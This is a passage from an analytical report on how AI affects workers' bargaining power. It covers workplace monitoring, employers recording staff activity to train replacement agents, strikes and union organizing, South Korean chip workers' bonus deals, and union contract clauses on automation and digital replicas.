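Employers have other reasons to use these tools, including some that would benefit workers. Software that detects a drowsy truck driver could prevent a crash. The OECD's 15 uses include tracking fatigue and health and safety, but its survey collected managers' opinions and did not count accidents. Among managers whose firms use algorithmic management, 27 percent saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. Accident rates before and after a firm installed the software would be much better evidence of its effect on safety.

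Proponents argue that software is fairer because it applies the same standard to everyone, while a supervisor may have favorites. Managers disagree about whether the tools reduce bias. Those in the United States commonly said they do, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias. A consistent standard can also be unreasonable. Both AI managers in the Minecraft experiment applied one standard to every player and almost never gave the top rating.

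That result also weakens the claim that software will recognize good work that a busy supervisor misses. In Almog and colleagues' experiment, workers rated how happy a high score from their judge made them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.41 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. Recognition strengthens a worker's bargaining position only if other employers can see it. If only one company can see a warehouse picker's record of excellent work, that company learns whom to keep, but b does not change because rivals learn nothing.

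Workers' bad records might follow them to other employers. Researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley found that some common monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies, Bussewitz reports. The researchers did not report that performance ratings were among the data. If ratings did circulate, being fired would hurt a worker more than it does in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, where the next employer knows nothing about the last job. Employers could then get the same effort for even lower wages.

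Involving workers seems to reduce the harm. According to a summary by FEPS, a European think tank, survey research in Finland found that algorithmic management need not harm workers if they know how their employer uses it. Fewer than half of the Finnish respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt they could influence decisions. In an OECD laboratory exercise reported in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), workers, managers and works council members consulted on the design of a new technology and agreed on one that they believed would preserve the productivity gains and improve jobs. Milanez calls for larger trials, and using such a design in a company under pressure to cut costs is harder than agreeing on it.

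### Recording how people work in order to replace them

Employers can also use monitoring data to train AI systems. An insurance adjuster who handles claims on a monitored computer is paid for the day's decisions but also produces a record of how to make them. If that record helps the employer build software that could do the job, v rises and the wage falls, so the adjuster has helped to cut their own pay. The record also weakens the adjuster's threat to quit, because the employer would keep part of what the adjuster knows.

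Meta ran the best-documented program of this kind. In April 2026 it told US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications, along with occasional images of their screens, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). It wanted to use the data to teach AI agents tasks they did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Meta said it would use the data only to train AI, not to assess performance, which in the model's terms would raise v but not q. In a separate memo, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and staff direct and review them. Meta was also planning to lay off 10 percent of its workforce, starting in May.

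At first, Meta employees could not opt out of the recording. Some worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents on their screens, and some feared they were training their replacements. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought the company was unlikely to grant every request.

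Meta stopped the program only after an engineer found that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company* (Washenko, 2026) reported the suspension on June 22. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that by September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the program was still suspended. Meta said that participation would be optional if the program returned, but it hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data already collected. The protest itself won only pauses and exemptions, and call-center workers, who have fewer good alternatives than Meta's engineers, could expect less.

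In China, the controversy has centered on files called skills, written summaries of a workflow that an AI agent can follow. An open-source project called colleague.skill, launched in March 2026, builds such a file from a worker's digital records to imitate how that person works. *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that training an AI replacement has become an implicit part of the job for many employees. Xu Kejia, a student who took an internship writing animation scripts at a Chinese technology company, found that the real task was teaching AI to write with human feeling, which often took longer than writing the script. In the United States, too, a software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle said that the team's experience had gone into skills for reviewing code.

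An intern assigned to teach the software can refuse only by turning down the assignment. Other employees may have no chance to refuse, because companies can build reusable skills from the emails and documents already on their servers, as *When workers become 'skills'* explains. Countries differ on who owns this expertise and what workers can legally withhold.

Freelancers who train AI systems sell their know-how openly, but they have little say over the terms. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, requires identity checks and screen monitoring for some paid work. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over Outlier's collection of workers' data. Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Regulators have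 made no finding of wrongdoing. Freelancers can refuse the monitoring only by giving up the work, so how freely they agree depends on their other options.

How much any of this lowers pay depends on how well the copies work. Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes a Chinese experiment in which a worker's clone was less capable than the worker. Mouse movements and keystrokes also record the simple parts of a job better than the judgment the job requires. If software learned only the simple parts, the remaining work could become more specialized and better paid, as it did for accounting clerks. But under Bosworth's plan, agents would also learn from the moments when a person stepped in to correct them, which is when expertise matters most.

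A right to opt out protects workers' privacy better than it protects their pay. Suppose a company needs recordings from 600 of the 1,000 people who do a job to build its software. One person's refusal wouldn't stop the company, so each might accept $100 to take part. If the software then lowers everyone's wages by $15 a day, the payment covers less than seven days of the loss, and those who refused lose $15 a day too. The Meta petition demanded that the company scrap the program for everyone, which would have protected the signers' bargaining power in a way that individual exemptions could not.

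## Strikes, organizing and political influence when employers need less labor

Collective leverage is the loss workers can cause an employer by stopping work together. It depends on how much of the work stops and how long the employer can manage without it. AI can keep more of the work going and help the employer hold out longer, but it can also increase the losses from a strike at companies that supply the AI industry.

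### Work that continues during a strike

In the earlier example, a strike that stopped all output put v at −20 and raised the wage from 75 to 85. Now suppose managers with AI tools can keep some of the work going. Every 10 a day this earns the firm, after software costs, raises v by 10 and lowers the wage the strikers can win by 5.

| Earned per striker during the strike | v | Surplus | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
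| 0 | −20 | 70 | 85 |
| 10 | −10 | 60 | 80 |
| 20 | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 65 |

At 20 a day the employer breaks even during the strike, and the workers get no more than they would by negotiating one at a time.

An employer in the last row could profit without its staff, so it probably wouldn't wait for a strike to replace them. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, a study of union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. AI should therefore weaken strikes most where it can cover for workers for a few weeks but can't replace them permanently. A strike would also let the employer test the software. If the software did better than expected, v would stay higher after the strike, and if it failed, the workers would return in a stronger position.

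Documented cases of AI replacing strikers are scarce. During a strike by graduate workers at Boston University, a leaked email from administrators suggested using generative AI to give feedback on assignments or run discussions of readings. After a backlash, the university denied that it meant to replace strikers with AI, and Reiber and colleagues found no evidence that it had. Ordinary course websites probably did more to weaken the strike. They held teaching materials, grades and attendance records, and administrators could give replacements access to all of it. The university locked some strikers out of their course sites, and other strikers deleted their materials so that nobody else could teach from them.

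Software also lets companies move work away from a strike. When workers walked out at five Amazon delivery stations and three fulfillment centers in the 2024 holiday season, Amazon said packages would not be late because it could shift orders to other sites. Suppose a company has ten warehouses that each ship 90,000 parcels a day and could ship 100,000. If workers at one warehouse strike, the other nine can absorb all its orders, so the strikers lose their wages and cost the company almost nothing. If workers at a second warehouse join them, the remaining eight can absorb only 80,000 of the 180,000 parcels, and the company fails to ship 100,000 a day.

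Amazon had a reason to play down the walkout, so records of late deliveries would be better evidence than its assurances. Reiber and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that Amazon hired replacement drivers through Flex, its gig-work app. They think the company probably did not tell these drivers that they were replacing strikers.

### Management software and union campaigns

Workers usually have to organize before they can strike, and an employer's software can make organizing harder. Teke Wiggin, a researcher at Northwestern University, studied Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted on joining a union in 2021. Wiggin interviewed dozens of workers and obtained records from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees US union elections. According to Boguslaw (2025), Wiggin found that Amazon sent anti-union messages through warehouse devices and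 the app workers used for shifts and pay records. Some messages asked questions that workers took as a test of their sympathies. The company also monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them nominally private, for complaints and plans to strike.

Wiggin calls another tactic "algorithmic slack-cutting." During the campaign, Amazon enforced its automated quotas less strictly and stopped automatically dismissing people who missed them. It also brought many human resources managers into the warehouse, because workers had complained that the department was almost entirely automated. Supervisors in any workplace can relax rules before a vote, but software lets a company do it everywhere at once and reverse it just as quickly afterward. Workers who compare a union's promises with conditions on the day of the vote will underestimate what they could gain.

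The union lost the first vote in Bessemer by 1,798 to 738, with 5,867 workers eligible. Boguslaw takes this as proof that the system of surveillance and discipline works, but one result can't show that. Amazon also held traditional anti-union meetings, and the following year workers at its Staten Island warehouse, under the same management, voted for a union. Labor officials ordered a second vote in Bessemer over claims that Amazon had illegally influenced the first. The union lost again in 2022, and a dispute over that result led to an order for a third vote. The Staten Island workers still have no contract. In October 2026 the NLRB was asking a federal appeals court to reject Amazon's challenge to an order to bargain with them, according to Law360's *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*. The delay of more than four years may have harmed the union as much as any surveillance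 software.

Predicting where workers might unionize could change organizing more than messaging does, because it lets employers act first. Leaked documents describe a "heat map" that ranked stores at Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, by their risk of unionizing, based on data such as staff turnover, calls to human resources and safety violations. A company with such a map can fix a grievance in one store, or transfer people out of it, before anyone has signed a union card.

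*Who's Got the Power?* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) cites surveys in which union organizers reported electronic surveillance in 14 percent of union elections in 1999 and 32 percent in 2021. The surveys end before generative AI, so they mostly reflect the spread of cameras and tracking software. Organizers may also have become better at noticing surveillance.

Workers also use technology to organize. Starbucks baristas built a national campaign largely on social media, starting with one store in Buffalo, New York, and reaching about 550. The company tracked likes and comments on union posts. It also let customers add tips to card payments only at stores without a union, and the NLRB found that it closed 23 stores to counter the campaign, which Starbucks denies. Reiber and colleagues deliberately left employers' statements out of their evidence, and one of them helped organize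 at Boston University. Their study is therefore better evidence of which tactics employers used than of how often or how well they worked.

### Chip workers and the companies AI depends on

AI gives leverage to workers whose products AI companies urgently need and can't easily buy elsewhere. The clearest cases are at SK hynix and Samsung, the South Korean companies that make much of the world's computer memory. In 2025 SK hynix agreed to pay 10 percent of its operating profit into a bonus pool, which made roughly 33,000 employees eligible for about 700 million won (some $500,000) each, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*.

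Samsung's workers had received far less, and membership in a union there rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union asked for 15 percent of operating profit and threatened an 18-day strike by nearly 48,000 members.

The union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, said in April that such a strike would cost the company 18 trillion won in operating profit, as 권 (2026) reports in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* gives a figure of up to 100 trillion won. Even the lower estimate comes to 375 million won (about $250,000) per striker, while each striker would lose 18 days of pay. Samsung accounts for almost a quarter of South Korea's exports, and the AI boom had already caused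 chip shortages, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). The labor minister mediated in person, and the union suspended the strike about 90 minutes before the deadline.

Under the deal, Samsung pays 10.5 percent of an agreed measure of performance into a new bonus pool, with no cap on individual payouts. JURIST puts the total at 11.5 to 12 percent. Samsung pays the bonuses in shares that workers can't sell immediately. About 78,000 employees became eligible for roughly $370,000 each, and nearly 74 percent of voting members approved the deal, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026).

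Samsung employees who make phones, televisions and appliances got much less than the chip workers. A lawmaker who questioned Choi in October put their settlement payment at 6 million won, about $4,000. Both groups work for the same employer under the same labor law, so the difference must come from their divisions' profits and market position. Choi said that in the 2027 talks the union would consider subcontractors' contribution.

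The gap also damaged the union. A smaller union for the consumer divisions went to court to block the deal. By June 4, the main union had 58,270 members, fewer than the 64,440 it needed for a majority of the workforce, as 김 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어*.

The threat of a strike can't fully explain these deals, since SK hynix agreed to its 10 percent pool before Samsung's union had become a mass organization. Both companies were also making enormous profits, and they compete for the same engineers. Each settlement has become a benchmark for the next. Micron's unions in Taiwan, with about 10,000 members among 15,000 employees, want 15 percent of operating profit and cite the Korean deals, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 호황에 성과급 눈높이도 '쑥'*. Car and shipyard workers, whose companies gain little from AI, have made similar demands.

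These gains may not last. SK hynix had promised to pay its bonuses in cash and keep the scheme for ten years, but a year later it sought to pay 60 percent of them in shares. Members of the production workers' unions rejected the change by 25 votes, then accepted an even split between cash and shares with 57 percent in favor. The new agreement also allows the company to defer up to 3 percent of wages when it makes a loss. Individual shareholders are suing the company's chief executive, arguing that bonuses tied to operating profit need shareholder approval.

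The government has since narrowed what unions can strike over. Guidelines issued on September 3 exclude demands for a fixed share of profit and the decision to introduce robots or AI from mandatory bargaining (Lim 2026, *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*). The labor minister, who had mediated the Samsung deal, then said that the planned strike could have been illegal under the new rules (Lim, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*). The guidelines don't bind courts or undo existing agreements.

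Unions can still demand talks once a company has concrete plans to cut jobs because of AI, as 박 explains in *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만*. By then, the employer may have bought and tested the system, which would already have raised v in the wage formula. Workers have the most leverage before the purchase, when the guidelines give them no right to strike over it. Hyundai's union had demanded that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement," according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). The guidelines exclude such demands. Employers object that the rules still let unions fight the redeployment of staff, while one of the two national union federations says the rules violate the constitutional right to strike.

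Electricians, pipefitters and other tradespeople who build data centers have a different kind of leverage, because a strike delays the income the owner will earn once the data center opens. Suppose a finished data center would earn $3 million a day, and a strike by 1,000 electricians delays its opening by ten days. The owner loses $30 million, or $30,000 per striker. But large US projects often operate under agreements that ban strikes until the work is done, so these workers have to use their leverage when they negotiate the agreement. Their leverage also lasts only as long as the construction boom, because a data center needs few people once it is running.

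### Whether fear of AI leads people to organize

Samsung's union grew because workers wanted a share of AI profits, and fear of replacement had little to do with it. Other South Korean technology workers have made similar demands. Thousands of employees at Kakao, which runs the country's largest messaging service, held their first strike, over bonuses, in June 2026. Fear of replacement was more visible in the car industry, where the unions at Hyundai and Kia sought job guarantees before the companies deploy the Atlas humanoid robot. Those unions were already strong, so their demands show that AI is changing what unions ask for, but not that it is bringing in new members.

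American polls show support for unions but don't connect it to AI. Reiber and colleagues cite a 2022 Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans approved of unions. They also report that workers were filing petitions for union elections at almost twice the rate of four years earlier, and that nearly half of workers say they would vote for a union. The Gallup poll predates ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain its result. Frerick and colleagues report that unionization in 2025 was at its highest level since 2009. This must refer to the number of unionized workers, because the percentage of workers in unions has fallen since 2009. They also warn that a drop in union elections doesn't necessarily mean less interest in unions, because unions may avoid elections when they expect a hostile labor board.

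Unions were still nearly absent in 2025 from the office jobs most exposed to AI, which suggests that fear of AI has not led many of these workers to join. The demand may exist, since Golin and Rauh's experiment found that alarming news about automation made people more willing to join a union. But US workers usually have to organize one workplace at a time, often against an employer that can see their messages. The Meta petition shows that white-collar workers will act together over AI when a specific program affects all of them, though signing it was much easier than forming a union. Comparing petitions for union elections in more and less exposed occupations, before and after 2022, would be a better test of whether fear of AI leads workers to unionize.

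### If governments need workers less

Workers have also influenced governments, and some researchers expect AI to weaken that influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. As AI takes over that work, people could gradually lose influence without any AI system seizing power. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or minerals have little reason to invest in their people.

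The argument assumes that rulers have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Some historical evidence supports this. Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal miners and railway workers won political rights partly because they could cut off a country's energy, and that oil weakened them because it needs fewer workers and flows through pipelines. But people gain influence from being needed only if they are free to refuse, and being needed has often led to coercion instead, as on slave plantations, which depended completely on their workers. South Korea's government responded to the importance of chip workers by mediating a generous deal in May and by restricting strikes in September.

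The next premise is that AI could supply the output and revenue that governments now get from people. That is still far off, since workers receive more than half of US business output. If it happened, governments could tax capital instead, as rich states already do to some extent, so they need not run out of money to spend on citizens. But a government that relied on a few AI companies for revenue would find it harder to offend any one of them than a government that relies on millions of wage earners. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that automated security forces would remove a limit on rulers, who have needed soldiers and police willing to obey them.

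The argument also assumes that a government would serve people less once it needed them less. But people can vote whether or not they have jobs. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they receive some of the most generous public spending in rich democracies, partly because they vote in large numbers. This objection is strong as long as elections decide who governs, but weaker if a government ignores the result, because voters then need another way to resist. In March 1920, a general strike in Germany brought down a military coup, the Kapp Putsch, within days. A strike like that would achieve much less if software could run the railways and power stations.

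Resource economies are the closest available test of whether people lose political influence when their labor is needed less. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil and mineral exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency to become more autocratic as resource income grew. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) replied that the harmful effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments in many oil countries took control of income that foreign companies had kept.

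That timing matters for AI because private companies own most of it. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did the most political damage where the state collected the money itself. Private ownership of AI may avoid that problem, but it leaves citizens dependent on the state's ability to tax the owners.

Norway's democratic institutions were already well established when it found oil in 1969, and it remained a democracy. This suggests that established democracies are safer than countries where oil wealth arrives before democratic institutions do. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine worry about economies that replace most human labor, and no oil economy has done that.

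The Gulf monarchies are a closer case, but they fit the argument only in part. Their economies depend on foreigners for most private-sector work, yet these workers have far fewer rights than citizens, who receive generous services and public jobs. Benefits there depend more on citizenship than on labor. However, citizens have little say over how much they receive, and they could not force the government to keep paying by going on strike.

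## What unions have won and failed to win in contracts on AI

A union contract can weaken an employer's option to automate while people are still doing the work. It can forbid the use of a machine, or make using one so expensive that v in the wage formula falls back toward its old level. Contracts can also limit monitoring and require employers to pay workers for the use of their writing, voice or face. A union's gains depend on its leverage and, in the United States, on whether the law requires the employer to bargain over the subject.

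### When US employers must bargain over technology

The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain with their workers' union over wages, hours and other terms of employment. The employer can't change these terms until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock, and the union may strike over them. The employer never has to accept a proposal, though, and after a deadlock it can impose its last offer. Either side may refuse to bargain over other subjects, and a union that refuses to sign a contract over one of them breaks the law.

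The NLRB ruled in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden cameras, according to *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, a report from the think tank Center for American Progress. The law on replacing workers with machines is less settled. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's, partly because the company was only swapping one group of workers for another and investing no new capital. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that the duty should not extend to buying labor-saving machinery. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court let a cleaning company drop a customer without bargaining over the decision. It held that such decisions require bargaining only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business, and it expressly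 left automation for later cases.

Buying AI only to save on wages is a little like the subcontracting in *Fibreboard*, but redesigning a whole service around AI is closer to the partial closure in *First National Maintenance*. Employers therefore have a plausible argument for refusing to bargain over the purchase, and a union that strikes over it takes a legal risk.

Even when an employer can choose a system alone, it must bargain over the effects, such as severance, retraining and who loses their job first. By then it has usually chosen the system, so v has already risen. A union may also have signed away its bargaining rights in a clause that lets management choose equipment and methods. The NLRB made it easier for employers to rely on such clauses in 2019 and harder again in December 2024. State laws, which vary widely, cover teachers and most other state and local government employees.

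### What the clauses cover

The table sorts AI clauses by what they require of the employer and shows how each could affect bargaining power.

| Clause | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and consultation | Heartland Community College | workers learn what v really is |
| Limits on monitoring and discipline | UPS | lowers q, the chance of dismissal for slow work |
| Ban on layoffs caused by AI | Eastern Illinois University | lowers v |
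| Severance for automated jobs | Las Vegas casinos | lowers v |
| Staffing floor | East Coast ports | lowers v |
| Consent and payment for a worker's likeness | Hollywood actors | lowers v, adds pay |
| Training | University of Toronto | may raise b |
| Share of the gains | East Coast ports | adds pay |

### Notice, committees and training

Universities have signed many of the weakest clauses. *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding in Collective Bargaining Agreements Related to AI* (National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining in Higher Education, 2026) reproduces agreements from five four-year institutions, all of which refer AI issues to meetings between the union and management. Brown University must notify its postdocs' union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them. The union could file a grievance if Brown kept a policy secret, but Brown can adopt a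 policy over the union's objections once they have discussed it. Oregon State's committee has to meet only once a year, though AI can change substantially in that time.

Heartland Community College in Illinois must, on request, show a joint committee its vendor contracts, the intended functions of an AI system and the likely effects on faculty, according to a toolkit from the teachers' union AFT (2026). With this information, the committee can judge whether a threat to automate is credible, but it can only make recommendations.

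The National Center warns that a union can waive its right to bargain over new technology by handing AI issues to a committee. Oregon State's union guarded against this with a letter of agreement that preserves its usual rights, including the right to negotiate over the effects of AI.

Training clauses tend to be vague. The City University of New York (CUNY) has listed AI training as a topic for a committee. The University of Toronto went a little further this fall, after more than 6,100 staff prepared to strike over job security. Wexler (2026) reports in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* that the settlement included a letter of intent to make AI training available, protect employee data and have people review employment decisions. A short online course would probably satisfy the training promise, but it would improve workers' outside options only if other employers valued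 the skills it taught.

### Limits on monitoring and discipline

The Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS forbids the company to discipline a driver "based solely upon information received from GPS, telematics" or similar tracking, except for dishonesty. UPS must confirm an offense by direct observation or other evidence, and it can't record audio or video inside the cab. A driver can challenge a punishment through the grievance procedure, where the company would have to produce its other evidence. The word "solely" weakens the protection, because a supervisor can still use tracking data to decide which driver to follow and then cite their own observations as the other evidence.

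The Communications Workers of America has for decades negotiated tighter limits on monitoring in call centers. Its contracts with AT&T, Verizon and other companies cap the number of calls that managers may monitor and bar them from using recorded calls to punish staff. A cap is easier to check than a manager's reasons for monitoring. Both clauses protect the rent (the gain over their next-best option) that workers get because supervision is imperfect.

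### Layoff bans and severance

Eastern Illinois University agreed in 2026 not to eliminate any union-represented position through layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI, or to cut anyone's appointment level for that reason. To enforce this, the union would have to show that AI caused a particular layoff, and a university with falling enrollment can nearly always attribute it to its budget.

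The university could also shrink its staff without layoffs. If 8 percent of 1,000 employees leave each year and nobody replaces them, about 780 remain after three years. The University of Toronto had set off the dispute with its staff by announcing savings of $20 million through this method.

Other education clauses protect the title of instructor of record. CUNY's contract requires the instructor of record for every course to hold a position on the instructional staff. In March 2026, California State University (2026) itself proposed reserving that role for people, which suggests that management expects to give up little by making this promise. The proposal does not address class size, so one professor could be the instructor of record for 500 students while software handles their questions and essays. Employers can also use these negotiations to impose requirements on workers. By May, the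 university's counterproposal would also have required faculty, including counselors, to disclose when they used AI for notes or summaries.

Severance avoids some of the argument over motives, because it makes automation more expensive without forbidding it. In 2023, Las Vegas casino workers won severance of $2,000 for each year of service if "technology or AI" eliminates their role. A worker with ten years' service would get $20,000. If automating the job saved the casino $40,000 a year, the casino would recover the payment in six months, so the clause compensates workers much better than it deters automation.

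### The East Coast dockworkers

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) has the most demanding automation terms in the country. Its members shut the East and Gulf Coast ports for three days in October 2024, then returned to work after agreeing on a 62 percent raise over six years but not on automation. The union and the port employers settled shortly before a second strike deadline in January 2025. Nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, as Schuler (2025) reports in *Done Deal*, and it runs until September 30, 2030. It covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

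Under the longshore contract, employers may not install equipment that is "devoid of human interaction," and an arbitrator decides if the two sides can't agree on other new technology. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the union also won one new job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. The previous contract already banned full automation (S&P Global 2023), so the staffing rule was the main advance.

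That rule slows the loss of jobs without stopping it. A crane that works three shifts a day with one operator on each supports three jobs. If each operator can run three semi-automated cranes from a video screen, each crane needs the equivalent of one operator across the three shifts. The contract adds one maintenance job, so the crane supports two jobs instead of three. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116.

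According to the text published by the port employers' association, USMX (2026), the contract also requires employers to keep port work in the port area and give it to ILA members, even if technology allows it to be done from somewhere else. Without that rule, a terminal could still use human operators but hire them where wages are lower.

If a company ignores a binding ruling on who is entitled to the work under these rules, it owes $10,000 a day, and the union can stop supplying it with labor without breaking its no-strike promise. A large terminal might treat the penalty as a modest fee, but it could not dismiss the loss of its workers so easily. The company can get its labor back by challenging the ruling in court, as long as it pays the penalty in the meantime.

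Dockworkers also receive a share of the gains. Since 1960 shippers have paid a "container royalty" on each ton of cargo, to offset the jobs that shipping containers eliminated. Employers had been keeping half of the royalties above a tonnage limit. The new contract returns that half to the workers, which could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports. Because the payment depends on tonnage, it continues when machines take over some of the hours, but it goes only to people who still work on the docks.

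Employers argue that restrictions on technology reduce the number of jobs for dockworkers. In *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), USMX describes a terminal that nearly doubled its cargo volume after installing modern cranes, and says that hours worked rose by as much. But some of that cargo may have come from other ports covered by the same contract, in which case some of the added hours came from those ports too.

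### Hollywood's writers and actors

Screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was as worried about pay as about replacement. A studio could have generated a rough script with AI and hired a writer to rewrite it. Rewriting pays less than writing an original script, and the writer can also lose a credit and the later payments that depend on it. Under the 2023 contract, AI output does not count as literary material, so a writer who starts from it gets the same pay and credit as one who starts from scratch. Studios also can't require writers to use AI.

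The new contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps those terms. Its main addition, set out in WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026), covers the sale of scripts as training data. A studio must notify the union if an unaffiliated company pays to license scripts for training a commercially available public AI system that creates new material. The union can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any." A studio would not have to notify the union if it trained its own model, licensed the scripts to an affiliate or let a partner train a private system. Even when it must give notice, the studio does not have to pay writers anything.

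Writers had priorities other than AI in 2026, because their health fund was in trouble and studios were making fewer shows. The companies agreed to put a further $280 million into the fund over the contract, according to the union's summary, WGA (2026). Most minimum rates rise about 11 percent over four years. Members approved the deal by 4,282 votes to 456.

In 2023, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers. A producer who wants a replica to act in new scenes needs the actor's consent and must pay for the days the actor would have worked. Among other changes, the 2026 contract now covers replicas made from ordinary footage without scanning the actor. From July 2027, it also requires new productions to get consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. These terms are in the Association of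 Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

During a strike, producers also can't use an actor's replica if they would need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. This keeps them from replacing strikers with AI replicas of those same actors. But a strike normally comes after a contract expires, when the duty to arbitrate new disputes generally lapses, so the rule could be hardest to enforce during a strike, when actors need it most.

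Synthetic performers, which resemble no particular person, were harder to deal with. SAG-AFTRA was expected to seek a payment equal to what a human actor would have earned, which would go into a union fund. People called it the "Tilly Tax," after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was out of the question because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

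Instead, producers stated that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value," even compared with a replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define that phrase. Producers must notify the union and bargain, and the union can take a violation to arbitration and seek damages greater than the actor's lost pay.

Suppose an actor would cost $10,000 and a synthetic performer $2,000. The Tilly Tax would have raised the synthetic's cost to $12,000, which is $2,000 more than the actor. Under arbitration, if the union had an even chance of winning $15,000, the expected penalty would be $7,500. The synthetic would then cost $9,500 on average, still $500 less than the actor, before counting the cost of delay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and argues that uncertainty about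 the outcome will deter producers, though that depends heavily on the first few awards.

Another gap in the definition is that a character voiced by a real person isn't a synthetic under the contract, so a producer might hire one voice actor and generate the rest. The actors approved the agreement in June with 91 percent in favor, but only 19 percent voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

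### Employers who refuse

The British Columbia Institute of Technology turned down three union proposals in talks that began in October 2025. The union wanted to add AI to the contract's language on technological change, set up a joint committee, and require the institute to disclose AI monitoring and have a person review hiring and disciplinary decisions. Chris Hudson, a vice-president at the institute, told Phan Nay that AI was changing too quickly for contract terms on it to be practical and that the institute already had its own AI council. The union dropped the proposals to avoid delaying a settlement. The province's teachers asked only for a committee, and their union says the employer would not discuss it.

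The speed of change is a reasonable objection to a detailed rule about a particular product, but a poor one to a committee, which exists to deal with change. A film crew union in the same province, with about 10,000 members, has a contract that defines AI and makes employers consult the union before deploying a tool. Crystal Braunwarth, who represents the union, says the wording needs updating but still works. The wording comes from agreements that followed the Hollywood strikes, whereas the institute's faculty weren't willing to hold up a contract over AI. Leverage probably explains the difference better than technology does.

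The union for 14,000 Ontario hospital employees, whom provincial law bars from striking, asked an arbitration board to make hospitals give notice whenever they anticipated using AI. The board refused on August 17, 2026, because it considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to include AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter. This reasoning may help unions elsewhere, since many older contracts have similar articles. But the union had asked for notice at the planning stage, and a general article may not apply until a hospital has decided what to introduce.

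### How common the clauses are

The best US figures come from a survey of 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, asked whether their contracts required employers to do any of six things, such as give notice of tracking tools or let workers correct the data. Thirty-eight percent reported at least one requirement, 42 percent didn't know, and the rest reported none. Notice was the most common requirement, reported by 23 percent of members.

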